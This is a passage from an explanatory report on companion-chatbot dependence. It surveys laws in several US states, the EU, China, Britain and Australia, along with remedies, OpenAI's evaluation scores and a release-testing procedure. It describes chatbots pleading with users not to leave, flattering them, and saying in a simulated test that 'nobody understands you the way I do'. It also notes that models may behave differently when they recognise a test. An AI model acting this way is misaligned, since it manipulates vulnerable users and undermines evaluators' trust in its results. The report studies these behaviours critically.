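Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe $50 million. Children and parents can sue over violations of many of the duties, but only for actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

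Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and because the deletion has no delayed start date, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start on 1 July. On a plain reading, the state will not require break reminders for minors between those dates. A company that switched them off in January would probably not be breaking this law, but it would save almost nothing and look very bad in a later lawsuit.

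#### Other states

Tobey and colleagues find that all twelve laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and that all except New York's first law and Rhode Island's add duties for minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that Washington and Georgia use the same notice intervals as Connecticut, and suggests that companies may give everyone hourly notices for simplicity. Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age. Oregon requires further help, based on clinical best practice, for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

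More laws may follow, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law specific to companion chatbots. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. In its original form, it would ban companion chatbots for minors, require age verification for every user, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. The ban makes it stricter than any of the state laws described above.

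Other senators would let children keep using chatbots but restrict the product. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, a June proposal for a federal framework on child safety, privacy and parental control. A July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and bar romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

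The House passed a broader package on children's online safety in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate's versions leave its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, on addictive design and chatbots among other things. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless". An assessor can cite these bills as evidence of lawmakers' concerns, but not as duties that a company has breached.

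### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act contains two bans that could apply to companion chatbots, both in force since 2 February 2025. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second covers exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the practice materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be psychological or financial and can build up over time. The company need not have intended it.

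Theo's plea to Elena, in the invented case above, would probably not meet this standard. It is manipulative and changes some customers' decisions, but $30 in unwanted payments is hard to call significant harm. The EU's general ban on unfair commercial practices is a better basis for her complaint. The AI Act would be much more relevant if a companion used the same plea to keep a suicidal teenager from calling a parent. To rely on the AI Act's second ban, a lonely adult would have to argue that isolation is a specific social situation.

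Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act doesn't require repeated notices.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for a missing disclosure. In each case, the limit is the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage for large companies, and the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies, which include many companion start-ups. Individuals can complain to the national authority but can't claim damages under the Act itself.

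The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It could cover practices that cause less than significant harm. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but it would impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

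### China, Britain and Australia

China's rules deal most directly with emotional dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025 and issued the final interim measures with four other agencies in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and apply to services that simulate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction with the user. Companies may not design these services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing human company. They must remind users to watch their time after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and respond to signs of dependence or crisis.

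The Chinese measures also bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent. Many English summaries describe only the draft, so an assessor should work from the final Chinese text. To meet the duty to respond to dependence, companies must detect it, and detection is likely to produce many false alarms.

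Britain has no law specific to companion chatbots. Its Online Safety Act covers a chatbot service if users can share content or characters with one another, as on Character.AI, but may not cover a private one-to-one companion. Services covered by the Act must protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The government announced in February 2026 that it would bring more chatbots under the Act, so an assessor should check for amendments.

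In Australia, binding industry codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. A service that could produce sexual material or content promoting self-harm must check users' ages or otherwise keep that material from children. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Neither country's rules limit how long a child can talk to a companion.

### One evening under different laws

Suppose Priya is 16 and gave her true age when she signed up for a companion app that is clearly labelled as AI. She talks to her virtual boyfriend on the app from 6 pm to 10 pm without a break.

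| | December 2026 | January to June 2027 | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Notices at 6 pm and by 9 pm that she isn't talking to a human | The same notices; no boyfriend persona | No change |
| California | Disclosure that it is an AI; a break reminder by 9 pm | No timed reminder | By default, the session ends at 7 pm and she gets at most two hours that day; safeguards against romance |
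| Connecticut | No companion-specific duty | Safeguards against romance and guilt at 10 pm; no hourly notice, because the app is plainly an AI | No change |

In the European Union, the company would have had to tell Priya at most once that her boyfriend is an AI. In China, the company could not have offered her this boyfriend, and a companion that the law allows for minors would have had to remind her at around 8 pm how long she had been using it. In Australia and Britain, her rights would depend on what the chatbot wrote, and the four hours alone would not have created any duty for the company.

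If Priya wrote at 8.30 pm that she wanted to die, the crisis protocols in New York and California would apply at once, regardless of when the next reminder was due. From July 2027, if the company judged the threat credible and imminent, California would also require it to notify a linked parent or give her a direct way to reach a crisis line. The company must not notify the parent if doing so could put Priya in serious danger.

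Suppose Priya had claimed to be 19. In New York she would still get both notices, because Article 47 protects all users. In California she would get no break reminder today unless the company knew her real age some other way. From January, New York will no longer let a company accept a user's word that she is an adult.

New York's Article 48 applies only when the user is physically in the state, so Priya would lose its protection during a weekend in New Jersey. The company can't avoid the law by moving its office.

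### Age checks

SB 243 applies its protections for minors only to users whom a company knows to be under 18, which gives the company a reason not to find out. Newer laws address this differently. Connecticut's applies if a company had reason to believe the user was a minor. Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. New York's Article 48 requires an age check before a chatbot offers anyone the restricted features.

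Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong explain that companies will usually rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up the account. The signal is convenient and keeps identity documents away from the chatbot company, but it is wrong if a child uses a parent's tablet or someone entered a false age. In a web browser, where there may be no signal, proposed state rules would allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof of age.

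These age checks make mistakes in both directions. Suppose an app has 1 million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its check is wrong about 5% of each group. It treats 5,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so about a third of the people it restricts are adults. An adult restricted by mistake could lose a long-standing companion overnight and feel the kind of grief described earlier, unless they can prove their age another way.

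Users may not want to prove their age with a passport scan, because it connects their legal name to what may be their most private conversations. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that such records can end up for sale. New York's law reduces this risk by requiring companies to delete age-check data immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions. Until detailed rules are in force, companies must also offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

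In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. The objection is strongest against bans, which also remove whatever comfort a teenager gets from a chatbot. However, parental controls also depend on the company knowing which users are children, so they don't avoid the problem of verifying age. They also work badly for teenagers who are afraid of their parents or are exploring a sexual identity they haven't told their parents about.

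A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the protections for children. But under Adam's Law, adults would then have no simulated romance and no more than two hours a day unless the company actually knew they were adults, so few companion companies are likely to do this.

### Gaps in enforcement

The largest gap is that the American rules described above protect only minors from chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, simulate romance or encourage reliance. If Theo pleads with Elena, who is an adult, she must rely on the general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. There is a reasonable case for treating adults differently, since many want a romantic companion, but it is hard to see why an adult would want a chatbot to resist cancellation.

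Time limits are also easy to get around. California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one app can move to a rival's. The law also doesn't set a minimum break between one-hour sessions. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no company to enforce a limit.

California's main tool for outside scrutiny is the independent audit that Adam's Law requires by 2029, but it will miss many of the products that matter most. Until 2032, the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That includes most specialist companion companies and, almost certainly, whoever ends up running Character.AI, so the audits will mainly cover the makers of general-purpose assistants. Companies must publish a summary, but the full reports submitted to the attorney general will be confidential.

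The annual reports under SB 243 won't fill this gap, because they count how often a company referred users to crisis services. A company that made 50,000 referrals might have many users in crisis, a sensitive detector, or many false alarms. The reports would be more informative if companies also had to report how many people used the service, how often the detector was wrong, and how many users followed the referral.

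Courts may also strike down some of the rules. New York's ban on presenting outputs to minors as the chatbot's "personal opinions" restricts what a chatbot may say, so companies will probably challenge it under the First Amendment. Required notices and time limits may be easier to defend, and the law provides that if a court rejects one part, the rest stays in force. An assessor who relies on Article 48 should therefore cite every provision the chatbot breached and keep the general consumer-law claim in the complaint.

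## How to reduce dependence without losing the benefit

Most of the strictest rules above protect minors, so companies largely decide how their chatbots treat adults. The same qualities in a chatbot can produce both comfort and attachment. In one experiment described earlier, a caring companion relieved loneliness about four times as much as a formal assistant did, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmth also increased separation distress. Anyone assessing a remedy therefore has to consider both the comfort it removes and the dependence it prevents.

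### Plain goodbyes, breaks and time limits

A plain goodbye from the chatbot is the easiest remedy to defend, because few users want the pleading it replaces. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longer when the character pleaded, even though a prominent "End Conversation" button had appeared, so an easy exit isn't enough unless the replies change too. The experiment doesn't show that plain goodbyes reduce dependence, but a company hardly needs that evidence to justify no longer pressing customers to stay after they have said they are leaving.

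The case for break reminders is weaker because they depend on session length, which may be the wrong target. In Milton and colleagues' survey, self-described dependence was strongly linked to how often people used chatbots but only weakly linked to how long each session lasted. Tom, who opens his app for a few minutes whenever he panics, would never see a three-hour reminder. A daily limit would eventually stop him, possibly in the middle of a panic attack. Limits suit people who lose sleep to long sessions, especially if they can set the hours themselves.

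OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in 2025 but didn't say in its announcement whether people took the breaks. A company could find out within weeks by showing the reminder to a randomly chosen half of its users.

### Less relationship-seeking behaviour

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is good evidence that a cooler chatbot makes people less attached, though it also left the average adult feeling a little less understood and in a slightly worse mood. Those effects could matter much more to someone with nobody else to talk to, and only a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

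Making a gushing chatbot slightly less warm could also make users more attached, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth.

The trial changed humour, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of care at once, so it can't show which of them a company could drop without losing the comfort. It makes sense to remove claimed feelings and invented life stories first, because they also mislead people. Attentive replies are probably the last thing to remove, because feeling heard seems to account for much of the relief.

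### Limits on memory

Memory barely affected attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so the memory limits that New York and California will soon impose for minors may not reduce their attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial of 992 adults who discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, randomly assigned each person to a model that remembered nothing, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a questionnaire. People in all three groups felt closer to the model with each session. Average closeness was 4.16 without memory and 4.18 with it.

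The chatbot's memory did seem to affect what people revealed. When it remembered earlier conversations, the number of personal details people shared rose faster from day to day, although they didn't report confiding more. This result was exploratory and needs to be replicated. If it holds, limits on memory are better justified as protecting privacy than as preventing attachment, at least over a few weeks.

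### Encouraging human contact

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks him, says it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

This seems a reasonable reply, but it is unclear whether such replies lead anyone to call a friend. The experiment in which first-semester students texted each other shows that human contact can relieve loneliness better than a chatbot does, but not that a chatbot's advice leads to human contact.

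Using a chatbot may make people less comfortable asking others for advice. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after five days. The exception was the group whose model used a questionnaire profile. The researchers suggest that drawing on a form made the model seem more like a machine, and so a poorer substitute for a person. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the difference between groups was statistically significant only for experts. Comfort with asking people for help is still worth measuring, because it could fall before anyone loses touch with their friends.

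Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses to patterns of overreliance that recur or build up. In the donated chats they studied, 9.8% of users' messages contained a behaviour related to overreliance. A chatbot that responded to every sign would interrupt about one message in ten, often with advice the user had already heard. A company might instead have its chatbot start by asking about the user's week and reserve firmer advice for someone who keeps cancelling plans.

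### Whether to remind people that it isn't human

New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on such reminders. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation. They also worry that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who turned to the chatbot out of loneliness.

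The researchers' most serious concern about reminding people that they're talking to a chatbot is suicide. Campos-Castillo said that a young person who died by suicide had expressed a desire to join the chatbot in its reality (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). One case can't show that a reminder would cause such a wish, and the researchers think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. They want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026).

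The best argument for reminding people that a chatbot is not human is that some of them do lose track of this. Children may believe a character who insists it is human, and so may someone who is developing a delusion. Even people who know the facts may forget them during an absorbing conversation. According to the two-step model of how people react to chatbots, lonely people may never reach the step of remembering that they are talking to a machine, and a notice could prompt them to. But a notice that works this way will probably also reduce the comfort they get from the conversation.

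Two experiments suggest that a basic notice saying a chatbot is an AI has little effect on most adults. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A quarter of them, chosen at random, saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on trust, on how understood people felt, or on whether they planned to return. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. About 30% of them also remembered seeing a label, so an assessor can't rely on users' memories to establish whether a company showed a notice.

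A label that gives more information may work better. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It slightly reduced trust and people's intention to return (by 0.15 standard deviations), but they remained just as convinced they were right. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A company that sells companion chatbots could likewise tell users that it earns more when they stay subscribed, which most people are less likely to have in mind than the fact that they are using software.

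Another option is to warn people only when the chatbot does something manipulative. The tool in *AI Watchdog* (2026) monitors a conversation, labels the suspected tactic and prompts the user to reflect on it. Its test involved planning a trip and preparing a work presentation, so the results may not apply to someone in love with a chatbot character.

None of these experiments tested repeated reminders on isolated people with an established bond, so harm from such reminders is plausible but unproven. A clear notice at the start is honest and probably harmless. The case for interrupting an emotional conversation to repeat it is weak, unless the user seems confused about what the chatbot is.

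### Handover in a crisis

When someone is in danger, the chatbot should help them reach a person who can act. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. It has also expanded access to crisis helplines. Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

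OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, the kind that attached users often have. By October 2025, it was reporting over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations.

A handover to crisis support protects people from the worst outcomes but does little to reduce dependence. If the chatbot's manner changes abruptly when an attached user mentions suicide, the user may also feel that their confidant has left them when they most need support. The chatbot should keep its name and tone while it connects the person to help.

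### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on its October 2025 update to GPT-5 and has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It measured the improvement in three ways.

| Test of replies about emotional reliance | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
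| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer unacceptable replies |
| Clinicians' ratings (507 in the sample) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesirable replies |

The exact automated scores were 0.507 and 0.976, according to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. This is a 95% reduction in failures, compared with the 42% the clinicians found. The clinicians compared the update with a different older model, which may partly explain the gap. Pairs of clinicians also agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies in these sensitive areas, so a score of 0.976 means that the model follows OpenAI's policy closely, not that experts would approve of nearly all its replies.

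OpenAI later introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes. In an invented example, the simulated user, Nora, writes that she skipped her sister's birthday to talk to the chatbot. The chatbot suggests that she could still phone her sister. Nora answers that her sister never listens, and the chatbot replies, "Nobody understands you the way I do." When she talks about dropping her friends, it encourages her to keep one plan with them that week. Finally, it wishes her goodnight.

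OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports scores for emotional reliance in simulated conversations. A grader checks each reply against a written policy, and the conversation's score is the share of replies that pass. If three of four replies pass, including the last, the conversation scores 0.75. A test that looked only at the last reply would score it 1, and a test that failed any conversation with a bad reply would score it 0.

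| Model | Simulated conversations | Separate test for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.965 | 0.927 |

Small differences in these scores can matter in a long conversation. If failures occur at random, about 10% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply at a score of 0.989 (1 − 0.989¹⁰), compared with about 33% at 0.961. OpenAI makes the simulated users difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

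OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to its predecessor on emotional reliance, but reports a statistically significant decline in its self-harm score, from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both emotional reliance and self-harm. Because scores can fall from one release to the next, a company needs to repeat the tests for every release.

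None of these tests can show whether people become less dependent. ChatGPT could give Tom an acceptable reply every night for a year, and he might still be unable to calm down without it. A real Nora might respond to advice about her sister by moving to a more flattering app, and the score would not change. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges in its other safety tests of GPT-6 Astra.

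### Public benchmarks

Outsiders can compare models with a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the replies. INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, has 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of companion-related behaviour. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or neither. In all four models tested, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than those that maintained boundaries. Newer models have replaced those four, so the ranking is out of date, but the method is still useful.

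Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models using a similar method. GPT-4.1 rated replies to 100 prompts from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the average rose by 0.95 points a year. The researchers also placed their own trial chatbots on this scale, so an assessor can roughly estimate how attached people became to a chatbot with a given score, which a benchmark alone wouldn't allow.

A high score on either measure is a reason to test a product on people, but it doesn't establish harm, because reinforcing companionship isn't necessarily harmful. An assessor should also run the prompts on the finished product, because a persona can make the same model behave very differently.

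### Separate modes for minors

ChatGPT for Teens changes how the chatbot behaves but still lets minors talk to it freely. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers get break reminders and regular cues that they are using an AI, and parents can set quiet hours. The announcement does not report how these features affect teenagers' use or well-being. According to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*, OpenAI applies the teen settings when it is unsure of someone's age, so some adults will get them too.

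Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it planned to lower its interim two-hour daily limit over the weeks before the ban. Teenagers can still make videos and play interactive stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the stories as a way to keep teenagers using the site. The stories leave less room for confiding in a character, but they might not help a teenager who was already losing sleep to an adventure story.

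Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about the age checks. The ban also gave researchers a useful comparison, because users aged 17½ lost open-ended chat on a fixed date while otherwise similar users aged 18½ kept it. Tracking how the two groups' sleep, loneliness and use of other chatbots changed over the following months would show much more about the ban than counting blocked accounts.

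### Adults who want the relationship

Adults who value their relationship with a chatbot can fairly object that these remedies protect other people by making the chatbot worse for them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly conceded this in an October 2025 post quoted by HODL FM. He wrote that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. The people who prefer a chatbot's support also rate it most highly, so they would lose the most from a ban.

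A chatbot can help create the preference it satisfies. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a warm chatbot for a month made people more inclined to seek AI companionship. Shi and colleagues found that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to receive it. These findings weaken a company's claim that it only supplies what its users already wanted. But friendships and hobbies also make people want more of them, and few people would say that this alone justifies taking them away.

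Many remedies for dependence leave the user's relationship with the chatbot intact. Plain goodbyes from the chatbot and simple cancellation help users leave once they have decided to. Chen and Hiniker describe a precedent from online dating. Match Group had used messages about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. The FTC obtained an order that restricted deceptive advertising and required simpler cancellation, but people could still use the service to look for a partner.

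Removing romance or warmth altogether is harder to justify for adults. A company could instead make a cooler manner the default and let adults choose a warmer one in the settings, with a plain account of the risks. The character should not be able to encourage users to switch. Users could also set limits while they are calm, such as asking the app to suggest, on their third visit of the day, that they phone a friend. Overriding an adult's choice is easiest to defend when there is evidence of harm, such as lost work and failed attempts to cut down.

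### A release procedure

A company that wants to reduce dependence should test a new version of its chatbot on some people before releasing it to everyone. The trials by Kirk and colleagues are a good example to follow.

1. **Baseline.** Before changing anything, ask users how they coped the last time the chatbot was unavailable, whether they have tried to cut down, how lonely they are, and what comfort they get from it. Agree in advance how much comfort the company is willing to give up for a given reduction in dependence.
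2. **Change.** Alter one feature at a time where possible, and try it on a small group first. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, and they corrected its instructions before the main trial.
3. **Randomised comparison.** Get users' consent and an independent ethics review, then assign people by chance to the old or the new version.
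4. **Weeks of follow-up.** Continue for at least a month, because the appeal of a warm chatbot fades while separation distress grows. Keep surveying people who leave. If the most dependent users move to a rival's app, the remaining users will look healthier even though nobody has been helped.
5. **At-risk groups.** Recruit enough lonely, distressed and heavy users to report their results separately. Test minors only with additional safeguards.
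6. **Stopping rules.** Decide beforehand what would end the trial early, such as a rise in suicidal messages in one group, and let someone outside the product team make that decision. Checking the data weekly for eight weeks at the usual 5% threshold would produce a false alarm about one time in six. That is acceptable for signs of serious harm, but a company should not use the same loose standard to declare success.

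Suppose a company follows these steps to test a chatbot version that is less affectionate and no longer claims to have feelings. It assigns 10,000 users to this version and 10,000 to the original, and gets these invented results after eight weeks.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Can't settle without the chatbot, all users | 600 | 450 |
| Say it helped them through a bad moment, all users | 4,000 | 3,800 |
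| Can't settle without it, loneliest 1,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Say it helped them through a bad moment, loneliest 1,000 | 600 | 500 |

With the new version, 150 fewer people are dependent and 200 fewer are comforted. Many would accept that trade, since dependence is usually worse than missing some comfort. But the loneliest tenth of users account for half of the lost comfort and only about a quarter of the reduction in dependence. The company could restore the affectionate tone without having the chatbot claim to have feelings, then rerun the trial to see whether the lonely users get their comfort back.
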